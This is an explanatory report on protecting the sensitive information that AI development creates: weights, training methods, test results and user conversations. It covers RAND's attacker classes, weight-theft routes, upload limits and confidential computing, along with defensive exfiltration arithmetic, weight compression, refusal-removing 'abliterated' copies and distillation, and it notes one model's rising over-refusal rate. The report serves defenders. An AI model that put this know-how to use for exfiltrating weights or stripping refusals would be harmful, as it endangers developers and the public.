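# Sensitive information created by AI development and how to protect it

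## What does an AI developer hold, and who would want to take it?

Building and running an advanced AI system produces information that its developer often wants to keep secret. Some of it, such as source code, contracts and customer records, is what any software company has, but the rest is specific to AI. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer also holds the methods used to produce the file, the training tasks, the results of tests for dangerous abilities and, more recently, discoveries made by models. Companies have commercial reasons to guard all this information. Governments have also begun to take an interest, because some of it could help a hostile state or a terrorist as easily as a competitor.

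Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability of the time, have the most to lose. They disclose little about how they work, but a few research groups publish nearly everything, and their releases show what a closed developer keeps on its servers.

### One model, from raw data to release

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, is one such group. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of language models together with the data, code, training logs and saved versions behind them. The larger model has 32 billion weights and was developed in a series of stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, follows the Foundation Model Transparency Index in defining a stage as "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model".

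The Olmo team first gathered text from web crawls and academic PDFs and cleaned it into a pool of 9 trillion tokens (tokens are fragments of words; three English words make about four). They then drew a mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens from the pool for the main training run. This step leaves a pool, a mix, and the code that removes duplicates and sets the proportions. The raw text is probably the least secret of these, and the selection is harder to obtain. Developers often scrape raw text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND (2024), an American research organisation, noted in its study of how to protect model weights.

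Before committing to a large run, the team compared recipes on small models. These experiments leave logs of what worked and what failed. Ettinger and colleagues put the time for the 32-billion-weight model at about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. They add that this mostly reflects applying their best recipe, and that research ideas along the way could have made the schedule much longer. The logs may be worth more than they look, because a thief who had them could skip part of that research.

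In pretraining, the model then learned to predict text across 5.5 trillion tokens. Two short stages followed, one using material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one teaching the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. The software saves the state of training at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of language models, saved a state every 20 billion tokens and released 386 of them, and anyone can resume training from any of these. A security team therefore seldom has just one file of weights to protect. A long run can leave hundreds of versions, and the late ones are likely to be almost as useful to a thief as the final one.

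Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The Olmo team first trained the model on example answers, many of which included long reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. After that they used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error on tasks, each a question paired with an automatic way of scoring the answer. They ran each step several times with different settings. All this took about 9 of the 56 days, so much of what users notice in a model comes from datasets and settings that take comparatively little computing to apply.

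Versions saved between these steps can also behave quite differently from the finished product. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report from a Swiss public project about as open as Olmo, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) measured how often each version refused prompts that look harmful but often are not. Their 8-billion-weight model refused 3.6% of them after the first step of post-training and 81.5% at the end. Much of that rise is overcaution, and the test does not measure refusal of harmful requests. Even so, someone who stole the early version would get a somewhat weaker model that is far more likely to comply.

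The Apertus report also describes testing in unusual detail. Before release, the team tested whether the candidate models would help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse. In the scenarios with a malicious user, they also tested "abliterated" copies, whose weights had been altered to suppress refusals, to find out what the model could do without its training to decline. The findings went into a report with a recommendation from the safety and security lead, and the project used it to decide whether to release. A private security firm and two bodies within the Swiss defence ministry had early access. Testing therefore produces a report, the prompts and answers behind it, and an abliterated copy of the model, and it gives more people access. The abliterated copies of Apertus gave realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none was sufficient for assembly at home or went beyond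 what is already on the web. The same tests on a much stronger model could produce answers that work.

After a model is released, conversation logs accumulate, often at hosting companies rather than at the developer. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reported that intruders at one host, Fireworks AI, had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of software for notes and documents. Attackers also stole users' prompts from three other hosts for months, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, responded by removing 125 endpoints from its list of those that qualify as keeping no data.

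### What protecting information means

Security specialists usually divide protecting information into three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Availability means that people can get it when they need it. Stealing a weight file breaches confidentiality, slipping bad examples into a training set damages integrity, and knocking out a data centre damages availability.

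From here on, this report deals mainly with confidentiality, as does RAND's work on AI developers. One reason to treat it separately is that its loss is hard to undo. An operator can restore a tampered file from a backup but cannot recall a copy that has spread. RAND reported that this had already happened to a leading model once, perhaps twice, citing leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

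Organisations mostly rely on four familiar measures. They label documents by sensitivity, so that staff know what they may forward and software can block what they may not. This works only if somebody has recognised that the document is sensitive. They grant access by role, since an engineer who keeps the chat service running, for example, does not need to see the weapons tests. They encrypt disks and network traffic, which makes the data on a stolen laptop unreadable without the key, although a working computer has to decrypt data to use it. They also monitor activity by recording who opened what and investigating oddities, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files.

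Most protections for this information fail if an attacker can pass for a legitimate user. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described two intrusions at Fireworks in one month. In the first, a financially motivated group took billing information and "secrets", the keys and passwords that let people and programs into other systems. In the second, attackers came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and accessed datasets and other AI-related data. In both cases, Fireworks's own security did little to protect its customers.

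### How capable an attacker?

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the class with the same number. RAND designed this scale for model weights and listed 38 routes of attack on them. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same attacker classes and added parallel security levels for techniques and design know-how.

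| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
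| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but fewer resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
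| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by those institutions |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same skilled gang counts as OC2 when it attacks thousands of companies indiscriminately and as OC3 when it spends months on one target. RAND put insiders in OC3 because it judged that a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against a criminal syndicate, though the two defences share only some measures.

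RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by whether a system can "likely" stop the attacker, but for SL5 it requires only that a system could plausibly be claimed to do so. SL4 covers *most* standard operations by cyber-capable institutions, and those institutions in the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. A developer could therefore meet SL4 and still lose something if enough of those operations targeted it.

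The scale may make defenders look safer than they are. Experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has already built its tools also spends far less on its next attack than it spent developing them. In addition, the scale measures effort in staff and months, but Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported that hackers were using AI tools to automate their attacks. One person with several weeks and $10,000 can probably do more in late 2026 than RAND assumed in 2024, though how much more is hard to say. A developer that uses the table's headcounts to choose its security level should allow for this.

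### What the attacker wants it for

An attacker who just wants to run a model has the most to gain from the weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. An attacker content with the model as sold can more cheaply steal a customer's access token and leave the customer with the bill. Arghire describes hackers doing this, a practice called "LLM-jacking".

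A person using a stolen access token is still subject to the developer's filters and monitoring, so someone who wants help that the developer refuses to give has a reason to steal the weights instead. Nobody monitors a private copy, and whoever holds it can train or edit the refusals away. The Apertus team made abliterated copies of its own models, which are copies edited to remove refusals, as a routine part of testing.

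A rival laboratory may want training methods more than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that weights let their new owner use one model immediately, whereas a training method can improve every model the new owner goes on to build. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so even a modest lead in methods is worth money. Only those with the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method can benefit from it directly, but a thief without them can sell it to someone who has them. Rivals can also catch up without a break-in. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale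 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

An attacker who can change something that others trust can commit sabotage without obtaining any secrets. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, reported on a tampered version of a software package from the French developer Mistral. The package stole login credentials and also carried a destructive component aimed at systems in Israel and Iran.

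Blackmailers care least about what the information is, as long as the owner minds losing it. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) covers a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that many programmers use to connect their software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed at the time.

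In May 2026 TeamPCP used the same method, with a different library, against Mistral. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group offered about 450 code repositories, said to cover training, fine-tuning and benchmarking, for $25,000 or a reasonable offer. Mistral could also bid, and if no one bought the files within a week, the group would publish them all for free. That is a very low price for the working methods of a leading developer, but it is consistent with Mistral's statement that the intruders had not reached its core code, its users' data or its research environments. In September, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that code much like May's was on sale again, while Mistral denied a second break-in. If it was the same code, the "exclusive" sale offered in May would have been worth very little to a buyer, since a seller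 of files can always keep a copy.

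## How can a new kind of sensitive information be recognised?

The code that intruders took from Mistral was easy to recognise as sensitive because software companies usually guard their source code. An AI developer also holds sensitive information that few rules mention, such as a chat message explaining why a training run stopped failing, or a model's answer to a question about pathogens in a safety test. Someone has to recognise that this information is sensitive before anyone can protect it.

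A fixed list of sensitive items does not stay useful for long. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes how quickly attention can shift. Around 2018, officials and large technology companies widely believed that the country with the most training data would lead in AI. By 2025 they talked far more about model weights, although training data was still important.

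A company's data classification scheme also has no place for a new type of data until somebody revises it. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines such a scheme as a taxonomy of an organisation's known types of data.

### Three questions

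No single source sets out a test for new kinds of sensitive information. The test below combines a former US government definition, ordinary data classification and recent research on AI security.

1. What could someone do with the information that they could not do before, or not as cheaply?
2. Does an existing label fit it, such as trade secret, personal data, classified or export-controlled?
3. Do the usual controls (labels, access limits, encryption and monitoring) work on it?

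Existing rules are enough for information that fits an existing label and that the usual controls protect. If either condition fails, and someone who held the information would gain a lot from it, the developer probably needs new rules.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set an official precedent for asking what a holder could do with information. It defined "critical technical artifacts" as information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if anyone but the developer had it. These artifacts included model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. The memorandum added that future ways of building AI might rely on different artifacts. Because the definition depended on what the information makes possible, it could cover artifacts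 that did not exist yet.

It was still too narrow as a general test. It covered information that is usually specific to one model or a group of related models, and the memorandum mentioned training techniques and algorithmic improvements separately. It would also miss a pathogen recipe from a safety test, because the recipe does not help anyone copy the model.

The definition is no longer in force. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the earlier memorandum, and the new memorandum's published definitions include no equivalent. It tells agencies to help willing companies secure the country's most advanced AI technologies, including against malicious distillation, but does not specify which information this covers. It also calls for a classified annex, which may be more specific.

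How much someone gains from holding information depends on what is already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, exclude public machine-learning knowledge from their definition of an insight unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. By the same reasoning, the weapon recipes from the Apertus tests would rank low, since they contained nothing beyond what was already on the web.

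Whether a label applies should be a separate question, because labels do not always match the harm. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model could well break US law on nuclear secrets even if it pieced its answer together from public sources. Weights might be "born secret", meaning secret from the moment they exist, if the public could retrieve nuclear information from them. In that case a label would apply even though someone holding the weights might gain little.

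Conversely, harmful content can appear where nobody thought to apply the label. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, described tests in which the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in US arms-export rules asked public models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as controlled technical data. A missile schematic poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document, so the test has to consider content as well as origin.

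A label also has to be specific. Newhouse and colleagues point out that people cannot tell how to protect a file from the label "sensitive data" alone, because different kinds of data are sensitive for different reasons. More specific labels allow more precise rules, but they make classifying each new file slower and more expensive.

Many of the usual controls depend on first finding the information. Newhouse and colleagues describe software that searches for keywords, for patterns such as credit card numbers, or for similarities to examples that people have already classified. Free-form documents are the hardest to classify. NIST's *Data Classification Practices* (2026), a draft practical guide, reports a project that used commercial tools to find and label such documents in a synthetic dataset. These tools probably do worst on new kinds of information, because a useful training trick, for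 example, has no standard format to search for, and nobody has collected examples for a classifier to learn from.

Files also tend to lose their labels when they move between organisations, which Newhouse and colleagues call one of the largest challenges for most organisations. AI developers face this risk because they buy training data from suppliers such as Mercor.

Probably no one person can answer all three questions. Newhouse and colleagues recommend that the people who understand the data's purpose work with compliance staff and with whoever runs the systems that store it. At an AI developer, a researcher would usually have to explain what someone could do with the information, a lawyer would have to identify which labels apply, and a security engineer would have to assess whether the controls work. They should do this soon after someone creates the information, while its origin and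 purpose are still clear.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a more detailed way to think about algorithmic insights, their term for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They describe an insight by six properties:

- Size and complexity: how much a thief has to carry away. A new prompt format takes a few sentences to explain, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
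- Access: how many people need the insight for their work. A small research team may be able to keep a secret, but engineers and IT staff often have to know a technique in order to apply it.
- Medium and location: whether the insight sits in code, documents, slides or somebody's memory. This determines which methods of spying could reach it.
- Observability: whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, whereas competitors could easily notice and copy the idea of models that reason before answering.
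- Transferability: whether the insight also works on other models, hardware and tasks.
- Shelf life: how long it gives its owner an advantage. The advantage ends when a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it, which may take weeks or years.

Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an attacker would want it.

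Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Large, complicated insights are harder to steal, but a valuable insight can be simple. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Attention lets a model weigh each part of a text against the others. It transformed the field, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

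This finding rests on expert judgement. The researchers consulted 20 specialists and reviewed selected literature, but did not try to measure the damage from particular thefts. Still, a few clear examples show that a developer cannot rely on file size to protect its best ideas. Size gives somewhat more protection to model weights, which the developer can keep on a limited number of servers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make each of their security levels a set of measures, rather than assigning one control to each kind of insight, because the same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads. An attacker can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to describe the recipe, and a control chosen for one of these routes leaves the others open.

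### An example: learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was once an unpublished insight. People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first then learns by trial and error to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the core technique in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions.

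Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to illustrate what a thief could have gained before publication, but they do not assess it against all six properties. Assessing it against all six shows how awkward it would have been to protect.

The idea takes very little information to describe, but making it work well also requires the comparisons, instructions for the people making them, and a suitable learning algorithm with the right settings. An experienced team that had heard only the idea could probably have worked out much of the rest, given time.

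Access would have been fairly wide. A few researchers might have known the whole method, but engineers would have had to run it, and the people comparing answers would have seen part of it every day. The insight would also have existed in code, research notes, written instructions, the collected comparisons and the researchers' memories.

Outsiders could have observed it only in part, and only after the developer released a finished model. Users would have noticed that the model followed instructions better, but they could not have worked out why from this alone.

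RLHF was so valuable because it was transferable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a thief could have used it to greatly improve any large language model they were able to train. But a thief in early 2017 might have had to wait for that benefit, because the 2017 paper dealt with video games and simulated robots, and language models good enough to make the method so useful came later.

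The method's shelf life depends on whether one counts the exclusive advantage or the underlying idea. The advantage ended with publication, and might have ended earlier if another group had found the method. The idea lasted much longer. Developers have since found ways to learn from comparisons without a separate scoring model, and the Olmo team was still training on pairs of better and worse answers in 2025.

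Before it was published, RLHF would have counted as a trade secret under the three-question test. The usual controls, encryption and access limits, could have protected the code and the comparisons, but they would have done little to stop a researcher from explaining the idea to a friend.

### What existing lists include

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what a developer would have to protect against the most capable states. Their standard is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It lists four kinds of critical asset:

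- "covered models", which are frontier models that pass a capability threshold set by the developer
- AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable abilities
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off)
- outputs, which an attacker could use to distil or reverse-engineer a model

The standard covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, which is why inputs are on the list.

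The draft also adapts US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues replace "classified information" in those rules with "SL5-protected information", meaning covered models and secrets. A company could then protect its secrets much as a state does, without waiting for a government to classify them. Their main example of a company that might need this is one close to automating its own AI research.

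Ordinary companies rank information differently. GitLab, which makes software development tools, publishes a four-colour scheme. Red is for customers' private data, whose exposure could at worst put GitLab out of business. Orange covers personal data, GitLab's intellectual property, unpublished financial information and customer contracts. Most internal messages are Yellow, and Green information is public.

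This order makes sense for a company that stores other companies' code. But a frontier developer that copied it would presumably class its model weights and training methods as intellectual property, and so rank them below a customer's private files. A single customer's file can be very sensitive, but losing the weights would probably do the developer more damage.

Such schemes also tend to consider only some of the people a leak could harm. In Microsoft's documentation for labelling software, each classification describes the risk to the business from unauthorised disclosure. GitLab also considers harm to customers, employees and partners. Neither gives much weight to people with no connection to the company, who would suffer most if a working weapon recipe leaked from a safety test.

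Two of GitLab's rules would transfer well to AI. The first is that passwords and keys take the highest classification of anything they protect, so the key to a weight file would be as sensitive as the weights. The second is that harmless details can become sensitive in combination. An employee's name is Yellow, but the name combined with travel dates and a work site is Orange because it reveals where the person will be. Similarly, a single training setting may mean little to a rival, but the full list of settings, the data mix and the order of training stages together amount to a training recipe.

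The SL5 list also has gaps. It includes outputs because they could help someone copy a model. That is a good reason to guard large collections of answers, but not to guard a single dangerous answer or private conversation more closely than any other.

### The kinds of information compared

The table below covers a wider range. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss size and shelf life only for insights, so the last two columns are rough estimates for everything else.

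| Kind of information | What it is | What a thief gains | How small it is | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | A working copy without the developer's filters or monitoring | Large: about 64 gigabytes for 32 billion weights at two bytes each, and usually far more for leading models | Until equally good models are freely available, perhaps months to a few years |
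| Training methods and design know-how | Techniques that improve how developers build or run models | A head start on future models, given enough chips, data and engineers | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Weeks to years |
| Answers and reasoning traces | Text a model writes for users or while working towards an answer | Material for training another model to imitate it | One answer is tiny, but imitation usually takes a great many | Until a better model is available to imitate |
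| Training data and graded tasks | Selected text, example answers, and tasks with automatic scoring | A shortcut to similar abilities, and clues to the developer's plans | One short task to trillions of tokens | Often years, but less for tasks that models already solve easily |
| Held-out test sets | Test questions kept out of training | Misleadingly high scores for a model trained on them | Often a single file | Until the questions spread or models solve nearly all of them |
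| User conversations | Prompts, uploaded files and answers | Personal details, business secrets or passwords | One message can be enough | Until someone changes the password, but decades for some personal facts |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Reports, prompts and answers from tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm | A harmful method, or knowledge of which model to misuse and how | One paragraph to a long report | Until the developer fixes the weakness; a weapon recipe may stay dangerous indefinitely |
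| Discoveries made by models | New findings, such as a software flaw or a chemical compound | Use of the finding before others know of it | Often a page or less | Until publication, independent discovery or, for a software flaw, a repair |

Only weights and bulk training data are so large that their size would slow a thief down much. The table also suggests that it would be a mistake to set one expiry date for all AI secrets. A training method may be worth little once competitors catch up, but a weapon recipe is still dangerous after the model that wrote it is out of date.

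### Are these only trade secrets?

A sceptic could object that "sensitive AI information" is mostly a new name for trade secrets. Broadly, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies have long protected formulas, customer lists and manufacturing processes this way.

Sherman's work supports part of this objection. He divides AI data into seven components: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, and two kinds of tool that connect software to models. Many of the risks to these components are risks to data in general, and he argues that established measures such as access controls, encryption and monitoring could reduce them. He also warns that treating everything about AI as new can lead people to overlook protections that many organisations have not yet adopted.

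He highlights two exceptions, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, which encryption and access limits do not adequately prevent. Both involve tampering rather than theft. His seven components have no separate entry for know-how that people carry in their heads, so his argument does not contradict Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' findings about insights leaking through conversation.

The objection holds best for training methods, unpublished training data and graded tasks, which are valuable largely because competitors lack them. It also holds for a test set that a developer keeps for its own use. But when an independent group runs the test, the main harm from a leak is that nobody can trust the scores.

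It holds only partly for answers and reasoning traces. A developer may keep a trace secret, but it gives its answers to customers, who may use them for distillation. Discoveries vary even more. An unpublished drug compound could be an ordinary trade secret, whereas a flaw in widely used software, no matter who finds it, mostly endangers the software's users.

The objection mostly fails for user conversations and dangerous-capability results. Conversations may contain a customer's trade secrets, but they also contain personal information that needs protection even if it has no commercial value. A weapon recipe is dangerous because of what an attacker could do with it, even though a competitor might have no use for it.

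Model weights are the hardest case. They fit the description of a trade secret well, and their developer has a strong commercial reason to protect them. But a thief who removes a model's refusals can also harm people who have no connection to the developer, so a company that spends only enough to protect its own profits may protect the weights less than the public would want.

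## What would it take to keep model weights from being stolen?

The enormous size of the weights file helps a developer protect it, but in most other ways weights are harder to guard than an ordinary trade secret. They contain the result of nearly everything the developer has spent on chips, data and research, in a form that a thief can use immediately. The developer also cannot keep them locked away, because it uses them every time the model answers a question, and a popular service runs copies on many chips at once.

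Encryption only partly protects model weights, because a chip normally needs them in decrypted form to run the model. The model produces an answer by turning the user's text into numbers and multiplying them by the weights, so the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of many machines for as long as the service is running.

Stealing weights also does more lasting damage than stealing access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model over the internet. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks when an outside tip came in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes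 of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights, but if the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Most discussion of weight security relies on the attacker classes and security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists, 6 information security industry experts, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and 2 insider-threat specialists.

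Weights are easier to protect than a model's other components, which is one reason to study how to secure them. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Few tasks require unrestricted access to the whole weight file, so a company can limit access without stopping most work.

The team then compiled its list of 38 attack routes. It included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it in the real world, if several experts vouched for examples that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely. The routes fall into nine groups:

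| Group | Example of what an attacker does |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploits a software flaw to run a program on the developer's machines |
| Compromising credentials | Tricks an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | Attacks the login or encryption system itself |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finds a forgotten copy or a badly configured server |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploits machine-learning software, or imitates a model by collecting its answers |
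| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | Taps a cable, or picks up stray radio emissions from a computer |
| Physical access | Enters the building, or plants a device there |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampers with equipment or code that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | Bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets an accomplice hired |

Only one of these groups is specific to AI. The others apply just as much to a bank or a defence ministry. A developer with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. RAND therefore stresses that developers need a broad set of measures to avoid serious gaps, since an attacker needs only one working route.

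RAND also asked its experts how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. The scores are probably good enough for deciding which threats to address first, but they are not measured success rates.

The five security levels turn the list into sets of measures. SL1 and SL2 are mostly measures any careful company should take, such as installing security updates promptly, requiring strong logins, encrypting stored files and keeping logs. At SL3, a developer also gathers the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, limits how staff and software can use them, and runs a programme against insider threats. SL4 and SL5 add stronger isolation, protection for weights in use, guarded buildings and much stricter checks on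 suppliers. By SL5, the most sensitive work happens on a network with no outside connection.

### Fewer copies and fewer ways in

Deleting copies is probably the cheapest of these defences. Developers save versions of the weights during training, and researchers make more copies for experiments. Someone has to encrypt, monitor and eventually delete each one. A developer that keeps its weights in only a few places can also afford to guard each place better.

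The number of people who can reach the weights also matters and is easy to underestimate. A company may give only a handful of employees permission to open the weight file, but if it rents its computers, technicians at the cloud provider may have physical access to the machines, and administrators may be able to control them remotely. An attacker could recruit any of these people.

A developer can then narrow what authorised users are able to do. Someone testing a model on a thousand questions needs only its answers, so the developer can offer a service that accepts questions and returns answers but has no command for copying the weights. RAND calls such services copy-resistant interfaces and introduces them at SL3. They work less well for researchers who study a model's internal workings, who need to see the weights or the numbers the model computes from them. The developer can require these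 researchers to submit their programs for review, then run the programs where the weights are stored and return only the results.

For operations that must remain possible, such as moving the weights to a new data centre, the developer can require two people to approve each request. A stronger version splits the decryption key so that neither person can use it alone. One bribed employee then cannot steal the weights, but two employees working together could, as could an attacker who tricks both into approving what looks like a routine request. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls suggests rotating the people who approve requests to make collusion harder.

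### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because the file is so large, a developer can also slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold it. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Through a connection that carries at most 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, copying it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, so 1 terabyte does not overstate the size of a leading model. The table gives transfer times for other sizes and speeds.

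| What the thief copies | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes | 2.5 years | 9 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| The same file at half the size | 46 days | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| The same file at a quarter of the size | 23 days | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 64 gigabytes (a model with 32 billion weights) | 6 days | 1.4 hours | 51 seconds |

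A thief can steal the weights faster by compressing the file first. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding it to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. This would shorten the 93 days to 23. But the thief has to run a compression program on the machines that hold the weights, and the developer may be able to prevent this by allowing only approved programs on those machines.

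A thief could also save time by copying only part of the file, but the value of the copy would fall faster than the time needed to take it. A language model passes text through all its layers in turn, so a tenth of the weights would not normally work as a weaker model. A thief who had nearly all of the weights might be able to train replacements for the rest, so it would be risky to assume that a theft interrupted on day 85 had failed.

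The limit also has to apply to all outgoing connections together, because ten connections at 1 megabit per second each would let the whole terabyte out in just over nine days.

How low a developer can set the limit depends on who uses the model. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text per second, enough for about 5,600 people reading continuously at 250 words a minute. That limit could work for a company's own researchers, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

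*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post, predicts that the total output of a developer's most powerful model over its lifetime will probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model's weights. This is encouraging for defenders, but theft would still be possible. If the total output were 100 times the size of the weights, a thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic would have a complete copy by the end of the model's life.

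The post suggests reducing the legitimate traffic so that the developer can lower the limit. The developer trains a weak model that it would not mind losing to imitate the strong one, and puts a copy on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the strong model's next token. The system needs very few bits to send the token when the prediction is good, and more when it is poor. The copy outside uses the same predictions to reconstruct the text.

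Rinberg and co-authors, including Keri Warr of Anthropic, report in a post that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its weights. Follow-up work looks at how to verify that outgoing text is what the model would have produced, which would make it harder to hide weights among ordinary answers.

Upload limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. A reader commenting on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this helps the defender, because if copying over the network is slow enough, the attacker has to attempt a physical theft. That is riskier for most criminals, but a state with agents in the right place might manage it.

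### Encryption while the model runs

Confidential computing tries to protect the weights at the moment when the chip has to decrypt them. It treats the rest of the computer as untrusted, including its operating system and administrators, and keeps the decrypted data inside a protected area of the hardware. On an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, the full process would work roughly as follows:

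1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip can use to prove its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. This is called attestation.
3. The system that holds the decryption key for the weights checks the record. It releases the key only to a genuine chip running approved software.
4. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory and then decrypts them.
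5. The chip computes the answer and encrypts it before it allows the host to read that memory again.

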